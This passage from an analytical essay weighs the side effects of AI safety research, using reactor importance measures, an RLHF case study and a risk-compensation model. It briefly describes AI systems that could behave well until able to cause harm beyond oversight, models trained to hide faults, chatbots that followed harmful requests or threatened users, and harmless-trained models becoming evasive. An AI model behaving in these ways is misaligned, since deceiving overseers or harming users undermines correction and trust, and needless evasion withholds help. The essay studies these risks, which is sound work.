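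Birnbaum importance can be calculated for N, but its units differ from those of the other parameters. It is 0.00000125 catastrophes per deployment for N and 0.1 catastrophes per year for m. If the units are ignored, m looks 80,000 times as important as N. If the analyst counts deployments in thousands, the ratio drops to 80, although the risk is the same.

FV avoids both problems because it is a ratio of two risks. The FV of N is 1, since no deployments would mean no risk in this model. That is correct but doesn't much help a funder, who wants to know how far N will rise when m falls.

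### The differential importance measure

Borgonovo and Apostolakis (2001), in *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making*, proposed a score for decisions that affect several events at once. To use their differential importance measure (DIM), the analyst first writes down how far each parameter would move. A parameter's DIM is its share of the resulting change in risk:

DIMⱼ = (∂R/∂xⱼ)dxⱼ / Σᵢ(∂R/∂xᵢ)dxᵢ

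Here xⱼ is the parameter being scored and dxⱼ is a small change in it. The denominator adds up the same slope-times-change product for every parameter, so the shares sum to 1.

DIM is additive, so a group's share is the sum of its members' shares. FV is not additive. In the AI model, m, d and h each have an FV of 0.8, and the three together also have an FV of 0.8, because they share one path. Birnbaum importance has no version for groups. As Borgonovo explains, a partial derivative describes one variable at a time, and only the differential (the sum in DIM's denominator) captures joint changes.

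DIM also solves the problem of units, because multiplying a slope by a change in its parameter always gives a change in risk. Antoniano-Villalobos, Borgonovo and Siriwardena (2018), in *Which parameters are important?*, illustrate this with a system of two parts that runs until both have failed. Each part's lifetime is described by two parameters, one measured in units of time and the other a pure number. The first part has the steeper slope for one parameter and the second part for the other, so we can't tell from the slopes alone which part matters more. If all four parameters change by the same percentage, the shares add up to 0.61 for the first part and 0.39 for the second.

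The formula also shows the assumptions behind the older scores. If every parameter changes by the same absolute amount, that amount cancels out of the fraction, and the parameters rank as they do under the Birnbaum score. The ranking matches FV if they all change by the same percentage instead. RAW generally gives a different ranking from either.

Borgonovo ranked 20 events from a published reactor model under both assumptions, using made-up probabilities where the original gave none. Switching from equal percentage changes to equal absolute changes moved the first event to seventh place and the fifteenth to first. The correlation between the two rankings, weighted toward the top places, was −0.32, so the top events under one assumption tended not to be the top events under the other.

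Neither assumption fits a capability side effect, because both suppose that all the parameters rise together or fall together, whereas m falls in direction A while N, h and s rise. *From differential to difference importance measures for Markov reliability models* (2010) bases its versions of DIM on directional derivatives, which give the slope along a chosen combination of changes. A research programme can also be thought of as a direction, meaning the combination of changes it makes to the risk model's parameters.

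DIM is meant for small changes, so the table below applies it to a tenth-size version of direction A.

| Parameter | Change in the parameter | Contribution to the change in R | DIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | −5% | −4.0% | −1.33 |
| N | +5% | +5.0% | 1.67 |
| h | +2% | +1.6% | 0.53 |
| s | +2% | +0.4% | 0.13 |
| Total | | +3.0% | 1.00 |

R rises overall here, so a negative share means that the change in that parameter lowers R. Recalculating R in full gives a rise of 2.8 per cent, which shows that the approximation is good for a change of this size. Because DIM is additive, the shares of the two capability terms, h and s, sum to about 0.67, compared with 1.67 for deployment. In this example, holding back deployment would therefore lower R more than preventing the gain in capability.

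The shares become hard to interpret when the net change is close to zero. If N rises by 2.1 per cent instead of 5, the total change is only 0.1 per cent, and the shares are −40 for m, 21 for N, 16 for h and 4 for s. If N rises by 1.9 per cent, the total is −0.1 per cent and every share changes sign. At exactly 2 per cent, the denominator is zero and DIM is undefined. Antoniano-Villalobos and her colleagues therefore define their version only for nonzero total changes.

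This limitation is awkward for alignment research because the hardest decisions are those where the benefit and the side effects nearly cancel. The simplest remedy is to report the contributions before dividing them by the total. In the case with N at 2.1 per cent, they are −4.0, +2.1, +1.6 and +0.4 per cent, which are easy to read.

A more basic limitation is that analysts must estimate the side effects before DIM can count them. Antoniano-Villalobos and colleagues let the analyst choose which changes to enter. An analyst who enters only the 5 per cent fall in m gets a share of 1 for m and a 4 per cent fall in risk, as FV would predict.

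### Maintenance that takes equipment out of service

Nuclear engineers already weigh one kind of safety work against its side effect. Maintenance makes a pump less likely to fail, but the pump can't protect the reactor while it is taken apart. The US Maintenance Rule, issued in 1991, requires plants to balance the failures that maintenance prevents against the time that it makes equipment unavailable (10 CFR 50.65(a)(3), set out in the NRC's *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants*, 2012). Plants must review this balance at least once every refuelling cycle, with no more than 24 months between reviews.

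EPRI's *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance* (2002), a technical report from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, works out the balance mathematically. Let F be the probability that a piece of equipment has failed when the plant needs it, and U the probability that it is out of service for maintenance. If the plant needs the equipment for about 7,000 hours a year, each hour of maintenance during that time adds 1/7,000 to U. With H for the hours of maintenance, the total probability P = F + U changes at the rate

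dP/dH = dF/dH + 1/7,000

This total derivative has two terms. dF/dH is negative as long as more maintenance improves reliability. The other term is the side effect. The plant is safest where the two terms cancel, and at that point extra maintenance would still make the equipment more reliable. An operator who aims for the best possible reliability will therefore do too much maintenance. For example, if ten extra hours of maintenance lower F by 0.001, the equipment becomes more reliable, but U rises by about 0.0014, so the equipment is less likely to be available when needed.

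EPRI then weights each probability by its Birnbaum importance to express the balance as a change in core damage frequency. The result has the same form as the equation for dR/dq, with hours of maintenance in place of research progress.

EPRI's practical test for adding maintenance requires more than breaking even. F must fall by at least about twice as much as U rises, so ten extra hours would have to lower F by almost 0.003. According to the report, the test doesn't protect against a wrong guess about what the maintenance will achieve. If a component already gets too much maintenance but its operator believes that more would help, the extra work will pass the test.

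Plants can also look for maintenance with smaller side effects. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Industry Guideline for Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2015) suggests analysing a pump's vibrations instead of taking it apart, and limiting the amount or frequency of work where necessary.

In 1999, the NRC added paragraph (a)(4), which requires plants to assess and manage the increase in risk before they start maintenance. Inspectors had found that some plants were skipping these assessments, sometimes before work that raised risk significantly. Under the Nuclear Energy Institute guideline, a plant should not normally choose an arrangement that adds more than 1 in 100,000 to the probability of core damage.

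The comparison with AI fails because a plant operator controls both terms. The operator decides how much maintenance to do and how long the equipment stays out of service, and can move some of the work to times when the reactor is shut down. A researcher who publishes a way to halve m does not control N. A developer can limit its own deployments, but its rivals can adopt the published method and expand theirs.

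In the example, if one company ran every deployment and held N at 1,000, direction A would lower risk by 28 per cent even with the rises in h and s, which is more than direction B would. The operator can also calculate how much is lost in an hour out of service with simple arithmetic, but nobody has a comparable constant for how many deployments follow a fall in m.

### What the scores are for

A reactor engineer might reply that importance scores were never meant to put a value on interventions. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' preference for direct calculation supports this. The committee made an exception for decisions whose effect is hard to calculate, such as sorting equipment into classes for special treatment, where nobody calculates how much the treatment changes the frequency of core damage. It also warned that a group of components may matter even when no single component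 in it does.

The reply is right about best practice, but people do use the scores to choose interventions. Laitonen and Niemelä describe plants that prioritize critical components for maintenance and inspection, partly in the hope of making them more reliable. The committee's exception also fits alignment research fairly well, because the effect of that research on total risk is hard to calculate. The scores are a fair guide to where the risk lies today, but a funder choosing between A and B also needs estimates for N, h and s.

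When an operator wants to change the terms of a plant's licence, the NRC asks for more than a score. Under the 2002 version of its Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC expects the operator to evaluate all the safety impacts of the change, then monitor the equipment to check that the analysis still holds. If the effects are uncertain and could reach many parts of the plant, the NRC prefers that the operator introduce the change in phases.

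## Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a test case

Estimates of how far N, h and s move when m falls have to come from real cases. RLHF is the most disputed case. Safety researchers developed the method, and it helped produce the most successful AI product of its time. One of its inventors has publicly defended his decision to work on it.

### How the method works

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next word on a web page. A model trained only in this way may answer a question, or it may follow the question with several more, because web pages do both. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, call this objective misaligned, since users want a model that follows their instructions helpfully and safely. At OpenAI, they turned the language model GPT-3 into a new model, InstructGPT, in three steps:

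1. **Demonstrations.** About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Comparisons.** For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. **Policy training.** The language model (the "policy") answered 31,000 more prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusted the language model so that its answers scored higher.

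The reward model learns from pairs of answers. Let r(x, y) be its score for answer y to prompt x. For a pair in which people preferred y₁ to y₂, training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores mean that a person is as likely to prefer one answer as the other, and a difference of 2 means an 88 per cent chance of preferring the higher-scoring one. Ranking is an efficient way to collect such pairs, because a contractor who puts nine answers in order supplies 36 of them.

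Policy training then maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave after the first step. The second term penalizes moving away from the imitation-trained model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates.

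### Why safety researchers developed it

Paul Christiano led much of the early RLHF work at OpenAI. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he explains that he expected the simplest workable alignment strategies to involve people evaluating a system's actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and training the system to act in ways they rated highly. He also expected simple versions to fail eventually, because people cannot easily judge the consequences of complicated actions, and because a system might behave well until it could cause harm too quickly for anyone to stop.

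He wanted researchers to work on those deeper problems, but before 2017 most of the machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical. RLHF was meant to show that such training could work. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) reported the first results, on simulated robots and Atari games. The human labels were cheap, since 5,000 of them took about five hours of work, or roughly $36 at the US minimum wage.

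A mid-2017 attempt to apply the method to language models did not look promising enough to expand. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI that year, and in 2018 he started a larger team, which finished its first language-model project in 2019. Christiano then took over the team, whose next paper brought the method close to what a commercial product would need. Some team members began using the method in OpenAI's products, work that led to InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021.

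### The early experiments

Contractors compared answers from the largest InstructGPT model and GPT-3, both with 175 billion parameters, and preferred InstructGPT's 85 per cent of the time. The figure was 71 per cent when GPT-3 got a carefully written prompt with examples to follow. In the result that drew most attention, contractors also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-size GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many.

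Ouyang and colleagues also measured several kinds of misbehaviour. On tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should contain only information from the source text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time and GPT-3 41 per cent. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter version that people liked so much, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

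The toxicity results depended on the instructions the models were given. When the researchers told the models to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two were about equal. When the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. They had told contractors to put helpfulness first during training, and they called the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps its greatest limitation. These results are direct evidence for the obedience channel, though offensive text is far less harmful than a catastrophe.

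Policy training at first carried an alignment tax, lowering scores on tests of reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and French-to-English translation. Mixing in some ordinary pretraining text reduced these losses on every test and raised one score above GPT-3's, but InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 in translation and on two reading tests. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. They presented this as good news for alignment, but a company with no interest in safety would have found it just as attractive.

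*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes two sets of comparisons. For the first, crowdworkers asked models for help and picked the more helpful answer. For the second, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful answer so that the researchers could train against it. Reward models trained only on helpfulness or only on harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging the other quality. Language models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into bad behaviour, while those trained on both sets were very helpful and much less harmful.

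The training's effect on capabilities depended on model size. Averaged over seven standard tests, small models got worse. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when they got a question with no worked examples, and stayed level when they got a few examples first. The training also improved the programming of models that the team had already specialised in code. The researchers described aligned models as more "deployable" and saw little reason to release any other kind.

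### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF, free on the web on 30 November 2022. John Schulman led the project, according to the podcast interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and could not recall a faster rise for any consumer internet app in 20 years. In February, Google announced a rival, Bard, and Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing.

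Christiano published his defence in late January, in the middle of this rush. The case against RLHF, which critics made in the comments on his essay and elsewhere, has four premises:

- RLHF made chatbots commercially viable.
- Their success drew money and competitors into AI.
- Safety researchers made this happen earlier than it otherwise would have.
- The safety gained was worth less than the harm.

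All four have to hold for the conclusion to follow, and Christiano disputed each of them.

### Was RLHF what made chatbots viable?

In 2016, users quickly got Microsoft's public chatbot Tay to post offensive messages. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, AI would still be a minor news story. He compares alignment techniques to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that exploded at random, so the mechanism is part of what makes the threat possible.

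Christiano replied to this kind of argument that imitation learning, in which a model copies good answers, worked nearly as well as reinforcement learning from human feedback. He thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations. He attributed its success mainly to its conversational design, easy access and the public not knowing how good language models had already become.

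The evidence suggests that "nearly as well" is too strong. InstructGPT's answers beat those of the imitation-trained model from step 1 about 73 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would be a tie. The imitation-trained model did better than GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a good prompt. Imitation therefore supplied part of the improvement, and reinforcement learning added a clear further gain. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had also found, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, that models trained on ranked preferences performed much better than imitation-trained ones and often improved faster with size. Neither study measured what customers would pay for, so this is only a partial check.

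Average quality may also be the wrong measure. One commenter suggested that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely based on the bad ones. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which soon began insulting and threatening users, seemed to support this. Christiano's main critic in the comments thought Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and called the result economically unviable. But the critic was guessing about the training, and another commenter pointed out that two earlier models trained without RLHF lacked some of Bing's faults, such as constant repetition. Microsoft may simply have done the imitation training badly.

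### How much money did it draw in?

The same critic estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. The critic attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

Christiano called the figure unreasonable. Spending on AI also depended on GPT-3, the surprising effectiveness of the transformer (the network design behind modern language models), Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest and many other causes. He argued that if each cause got this much credit, the total would far exceed the variation in investment to be explained. He also expected people to discover what language models could do by the time OpenAI released GPT-4, if not before.

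The critic then set out the arithmetic:

1. Total investment in AI in 2023 was somewhere between $200 billion and $500 billion.
2. It might vary by about 50 per cent from year to year, and about half of that variation depended on which products succeeded. That left $50 billion to $125 billion for products to explain.
3. A $10 billion effect would be between 8 and 20 per cent of that amount, which seemed reasonable for the most successful AI product in years.

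None of these inputs came from data, and another commenter thought the total was badly inflated. That commenter calculated that if four technology companies each spent $50 billion, each could hire about 55,000 people, a large fraction of their existing staff.

With investment defined so broadly, Christiano was probably happy to accept an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. He also corrected his own objection by noting that when causes are independent, their variances (the squares of their typical swings) add up, not their sizes. A hundred independent causes that each move investment by $10 billion would produce a typical combined swing of only $100 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Many causes can therefore each have a $10 billion effect without together exceeding the total.

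After Christiano and the critic agreed on the amount of money, they could compare their estimates of how much it sped up the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Christiano guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, it would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the new money would go more directly into building general systems than most AI spending does. These guesses differ by a factor of perhaps four or eight, although the dispute had begun with a claim that one side found absurd. The critic also worried that the number of companies in the race would make regulation harder.

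### Would others have built it?

Christiano had no doubt that someone would eventually have applied RLHF to language models. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano expected that Schulman would have built this or something equally good. Christiano added that safety researchers are a small fraction of the field and mostly aren't trying to speed it up.

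The critic answered that the only other laboratory to set up its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. The critic also argued that Schulman was a poor example of an independent inventor because he too cared about safety and might have stayed away if someone had persuaded him that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. Finally, the critic noted that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without anyone else setting up RLHF. The gap was actually almost two and a half years, which makes the point somewhat stronger.

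Google, however, had developed a similar system with a different method. As Bai and colleagues describe, LaMDA also used human ratings to make a chatbot more helpful and safer, but it relied on supervised training instead of reinforcement learning, and raters scored answers one at a time. A rival was already spending money on the same problem in early 2022, so a good commercial chatbot would likely have appeared without OpenAI's safety team. But this is weak evidence of whether the delay would have been three months or three years.

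In a footnote he added later, Christiano wildly guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 made him one of the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not one of the top 10. He thought he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a per cent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The last two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days.

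### What did safety gain?

Christiano defends RLHF mostly on the grounds that it helps later research. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need a way to learn from expensive human judgement. Researchers who have built RLHF know how to build the next version and can study RLHF's failures directly. He also thought it would be hard to persuade anyone to work on the subtle failures of RLHF before it existed.

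Critics replied that RLHF hides problems by training away their visible symptoms. Christiano accepted that some behaviour only looks fine, but doubted that visible faults would have pushed companies into deeper solutions rather than some other quick fix. Researchers can also train models without RLHF when they want to study the faults.

He made two concessions that weaken his case more than the critics' objections do. First, most of the follow-up research worked poorly on models the size of GPT-3 and only started working on larger ones. He had expected debate and similar methods to produce useful results at a much smaller scale, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Safety researchers could therefore have let others develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. Second, he thought the stronger argument for harm was that safety-minded people helped train large language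 models at all, which had little to do with RLHF.

Nielsen (2025) raises a different objection in *ASI existential risk*. He thinks the main danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning systems that outperform people at almost everything, is the destructive power it would give its users, and that keeping it under control does not remove that danger. He calls alignment "market-supplied safety", because companies will pay for the part of safety that makes their products acceptable. Nobody has the same incentive to pay for defences against dangerous technologies or for better government. Armed forces and criminals can also adapt alignment techniques for their own purposes. In a postscript he wrote that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he hoped he was wrong.

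Nielsen had been less sure in 2023. He described himself as torn, because researchers learn fastest from practical work on real systems and avoiding it could also be a mistake. His argument identifies the direction of several side effects but doesn't estimate their size. The comparison with Tay also overstates RLHF's importance, because without RLHF OpenAI would have used the next best method, which was already much better than Tay.

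### The counterfactual share

The counterfactual share of an effect is the part that would not have happened without the research. If others would eventually have invented the technique, this share depends mostly on how much sooner the research produced it. If RLHF would otherwise have arrived a year later, the research accounts for one year of its effects.

One commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work was neutral, and if not, it was harmful because of the capabilities it added. Christiano rejected both claims. He said that getting something sooner matters, and that this is the main effect of most science and engineering. He also said that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits before anyone can call the overall result harmful.

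The argument that others would have done the same work therefore reduces both the blame for ChatGPT and the credit for better-behaved chatbots. The critic complained that people who worked on RLHF had claimed their contribution mattered because it might not have happened otherwise, and so could not dismiss the harm by saying it would have happened anyway.

The share can still differ between benefits and harms, and the dispute depends on this difference. Direction A from the previous section halves m but raises N by half and both h and s by a fifth. If all of these changes take effect now, yearly risk is 0.00135, which gives 0.0027 expected catastrophes over two years. The table compares this with four guesses about what would have happened without the research.

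| Without the research, m would have fallen after | Without the research, N, h and s would have risen after | Effect of the research on expected catastrophes over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | +0.000008 |
| 2 years | 2 years | +0.0002 |
| 2 years | 6 months | −0.0013 |
| 6 months | 2 years | +0.00095 |

When the delays are equal, shortening them shrinks the effect without changing its sign, but the sign can change when they differ. In the third row, without the research, companies would have found another way to sell AI within six months and then run many more systems with the old failure rate for a year and a half. In the fourth row, better behaviour was coming soon anyway, so the research mainly brought the commercial boom forward.

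Christiano's position resembles the third row. His team worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially, so safety research got an early start, and he expected companies to develop it themselves once it was worth money. The critic's position is closer to the fourth row. In the critic's view, OpenAI could launch ChatGPT when it did only because the safety team had spent years getting the method ready. No one can observe what would have happened without that team, so the evidence does not settle which row is more accurate.

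A low share also has a downside that the table leaves out. If companies were about to develop RLHF themselves, safety researchers could have spent those years on problems that companies would ignore.

### Would withholding it have led to a later jump?

Christiano also argued that delaying RLHF would have gained less time than it seems. Language models would have kept improving while the public and investors underestimated them. Once someone made the models easy to use, spending would have risen faster and from a lower base. He guessed that this catch-up in spending would cancel most of the benefit of the delay. He would prefer the first systems able to transform society to cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, since a cheaper run leaves more room for a sudden increase in spending.

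The argument depends on his view that most useful safety work will happen when AI systems are close to being dangerous, because researchers can then study real examples of deception and similar failures. On that view, an extra year in 2019 is worth much less than an extra year just before systems become dangerous. A commenter objected that more advanced systems also help reckless people, and that society could use the extra time to decide not to rush.

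ChatGPT gives the argument some support. Christiano attributed its impact to a gap, growing since 2020, between what people believed language models could do and what the models could actually do. A less polished chatbot released in 2021 might have caused a smaller shock. But ChatGPT also shows how a safety technique can help release accumulated progress all at once. Nielsen uses the argument's term, "overhang", against alignment research, which he thinks lets dangerous capabilities build up unseen behind products that behave well.

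The size of the jump matters for the risk model because oversight takes time to adapt. If N rises from 1,000 to 1,500 over five years, companies can train people to supervise the new systems, but if the whole rise comes in one year, d may increase too. If that increase is large and lasts, an early release would be safer even though it adds several years of wider use. Neither Christiano nor his critics estimated how large that increase would be.

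### What became of RLHF

Researchers soon found simpler versions of the method. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists several that work without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization needs only a label for whether a single answer is desirable. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another language model compares the answers according to written principles. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), this saves human labour and helps with a common fault of RLHF, where models trained to be harmless become evasive and less helpful.

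From late 2024, developers put growing effort into reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as solving mathematics problems with known answers and writing programs that must pass a set of tests. A computer supplies the reward, so nobody has to collect preferences. The Chinese company DeepSeek used both kinds of training for its R1 model, released in January 2025. It trained reasoning on checkable problems, and general helpfulness and harmlessness with reward models based on preferences. Dividing training this way became common in 2025 and 2026. Preference training, often with AI systems doing much of the judging, shapes tone, refusals and open-ended answers, where a program cannot check which answer is right.

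This history can support either side of the dispute. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks directly improves skill at mathematics and programming, so companies had good reason to try it even if they had no interest in alignment. This suggests they would eventually have applied reinforcement learning to language models anyway, and that RLHF accounts for only part of later progress. But by then OpenAI had years of practice at running such training on large language models, much of it from RLHF. If that experience sped up the later work, estimates that stop at ChatGPT leave out this side effect of RLHF.

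### Which parameters RLHF moved

The evidence is strongest for the everyday behaviour that RLHF was meant to improve and much weaker for its side effects.

| Risk parameter | Direction | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| m, harmful misalignment | Down for everyday failures such as invented facts; unknown for rare, dangerous ones | Good for the everyday failures, from direct comparisons of models with and without RLHF |
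| N, deployments per year | Up | Good that use of chatbots soared after ChatGPT; poor on how much of the rise RLHF caused |
| s, misuse attempt succeeds | Up when training rewards only helpfulness; lower again when it also teaches refusal | Fair for offensive text and similar requests; none for catastrophic misuse |
| h, missed failure becomes catastrophic | Probably up slightly | Weak: large models gained on some tests of general ability and programming, but nobody has linked those gains to h |
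| d, oversight misses it | Could be either | Arguments only: RLHF may hide faults, or help researchers study them |

None of this work measured u, the probability of a serious attempt at misuse.

Even the evidence on N is hard to interpret, because most of ChatGPT's first 100 million users were not relying on it in high-stakes settings. To estimate the rise in N, an analyst would need to know how many hospitals, banks and armed forces adopted language models because of RLHF, and how much later they would have done so without it.

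## How developers respond when systems become safer

When their systems misbehave less often, developers may release more powerful ones or sell their systems for riskier work, much as a hospital might start using a language model because RLHF made it reliable. Trammell suggests in *Notes on risk compensation* that RLHF may already have made some AI companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would.

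Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. It can cancel some or all of a safety gain, or leave the total risk higher than before.

Crowding out is a different response, in which outside safety work replaces work a lab would have done itself. For example, if university researchers publish a good test for deception, a company may cut its own testing team. In the illustrative risk model, crowding out makes the chance of harmful misalignment (m) or the chance that oversight misses it (d) fall by less than the outside researchers hoped. Under risk compensation, m or d still falls by the full amount, but there is a rise in the number of deployments per year (N), the chance that a missed failure becomes catastrophic (h), or the chance that a misuse attempt succeeds catastrophically (s).

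*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses a case that resembles crowding out. One company builds a general-purpose AI model, a second adapts it for a particular use, and they share the revenue. Suppose that each unit of safety in the finished product earns 2 units of revenue, that the companies split this equally, and that each pays the square of the safety it adds. With no regulation, each company adds 0.5, so the product has a safety level of 1. Suppose a regulator then requires the second company to bring the product to at least 0.9. If the first company adds nothing, the second must supply the whole 0.9 and still makes a small profit. The first company then earns 0.9 instead of 0.75, so it stops investing in safety, and the product's safety level falls from 1 to 0.9. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both companies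 avoid this problem.

### A lab that chooses its own level of risk

To study risk compensation without crowding out, Trammell assumes that people outside a lab do all the safety work. The lab sees how much they have done and then chooses how far to push its AI. Let S be the amount of safety work and C the system's capability or how widely the lab deploys it. (S has no connection with the misuse parameter s.) The system either causes an existential catastrophe at once or turns out to be safe, and the probability of survival is

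P = e^(−C/S)

Survival is certain when C = 0. It becomes less likely as C rises, and more likely as S rises if C stays the same.

The lab gives a catastrophe a value of 0 and survival a value of C + k, where k is how much better life without AI is than catastrophe. The units of C are chosen to make this work: one more unit of C is whatever increase in capability is worth one more unit of value to the lab. The lab therefore maximises

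expected value = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives

e^(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S] = 0, so C = S − k

If S is less than k, the lab does best with C = 0 and deploys nothing. Above that point, substituting C = S − k into the survival formula gives

P = e^(−(S − k)/S) = e^(k/S − 1)

When k is positive, this probability falls as S rises. The table shows the results for k = 1.

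| Safety work, S | Lab's choice of C | Probability of survival | Lab's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1.89 |

If the lab kept C at 1 when S rose from 2 to 4, survival would rise from 0.61 to 0.78. Instead the lab raises C to 3, and survival falls to 0.47.

The lab does this because it compares two percentage changes. Raising C slightly increases the value of survival at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and reduces the probability of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The lab stops raising C when these rates are equal. If S doubles, C + k must also double, from 2 to 4, so C triples from 1 to 3. The ratio of C to S, which determines the probability of survival, therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

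Trammell compares safety work to a better way of growing carrots. Carrots become cheaper, so people buy more of them, and they may buy fewer potatoes if either vegetable will do. In his model, safety work similarly lets the lab give up less survival for each unit of capability. The lab then chooses more capability, and when k is positive it also accepts less survival.

If k = 0, the lab considers life without AI as bad as catastrophe. It then sets C equal to S, and the probability of survival is e^(−1), or about 0.37, however much safety work anyone does. If k is negative, the lab considers life without AI even worse than catastrophe, and safety work helps. With k = −1, the probability of survival rises from 0.14 at S = 1 to 0.29 at S = 4. Trammell thinks k is most plausibly positive, and in that case safety work backfires.

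The last column of the table shows that the lab's expected value rises with S, so by the lab's own standards the extra risk is worth taking and "backfires" may be the wrong word. For someone who valued life without AI at 5 instead of 1, expected value would fall from 5 to 3.6 as S rose from 1 to 2. The harm from risk compensation therefore depends partly on how far the lab's values differ from everyone else's.

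One commenter on Trammell's post doubted that safety researchers and AI labs differ much in their priorities. Safety researchers also tend to think that advanced AI could bring enormous benefits, and the commenter thought the two groups disagree mainly about how large the risk is. Trammell replied that people who care mostly about the next few decades are more likely to work on capabilities, while people who care about the far future are more likely to work on safety. He agreed that disagreement about the facts could be the bigger cause. If the commenter is right, better evidence about risk might influence a lab more than any attempt to change its priorities.

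### When capability reaches a limit

The model so far lets the lab gain without limit by raising C. In practice, customers, computing power and the state of the technology limit what a lab can gain at any one time. If C cannot go above 3, the table stays the same up to S = 4, where the lab reaches the limit. Beyond that point, the lab can no longer offset further safety work by raising C. At S = 8, survival is e^(−3/8), or 0.69, compared with 0.42 for a lab with no limit. At S = 16, it is 0.83.

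Survival therefore starts at 1, falls to 0.47 and then recovers. Trammell notes that Guest and colleagues (2023) call risk compensation in AI "the dangerous valley problem". His historical example is aircraft. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes. Early improvements led more people to fly, so more died, and later ones made each flight far safer. By then, airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly, since it would save passengers only a little time and money.

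The most important objection in the comments is that risk compensation requires what the commenter calls "meaningful restraint". Unless safety concerns are holding developers back, a safer system gives them no reason to change course. The commenter did not think developers were holding back, and thought they might never do so. Trammell agreed there was little restraint at the time, but expected more once systems offered huge benefits along with large risks. If so, safety work that does only good today could have a growing side effect later.

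The commenter also pointed out that, besides raising S, safety research helps developers reach a shared view of the danger, which makes it less likely that the most optimistic one will press ahead while the others wait. Trammell's model has only one lab, so it cannot represent this benefit.

Another commenter objected that some uses of AI pose no existential threat, so the probability of survival shouldn't start to fall as soon as C rises above zero. Trammell answered that C = 0 can stand for the highest capability that is still perfectly safe. He also tried a survival curve that is flat at first, P = 1 − C²/S. With k = 0, the lab chooses C = √(S/3), and the probability of survival is two thirds for any value of S, so the increase in C again fully offsets the safety work.

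The size of the response depends on the curve. Trammell suggests that his results also hold for P = S/(C + S), but with that formula the lab's expected value keeps rising with C whenever S is greater than k. A lab with no limit on C would have no best choice, and a lab with a limit would jump from deploying nothing to deploying as much as it could once S rose above k. The formulas are therefore a better guide to which conditions matter than to how much compensation to expect.

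### What the lab believes about its safeguards

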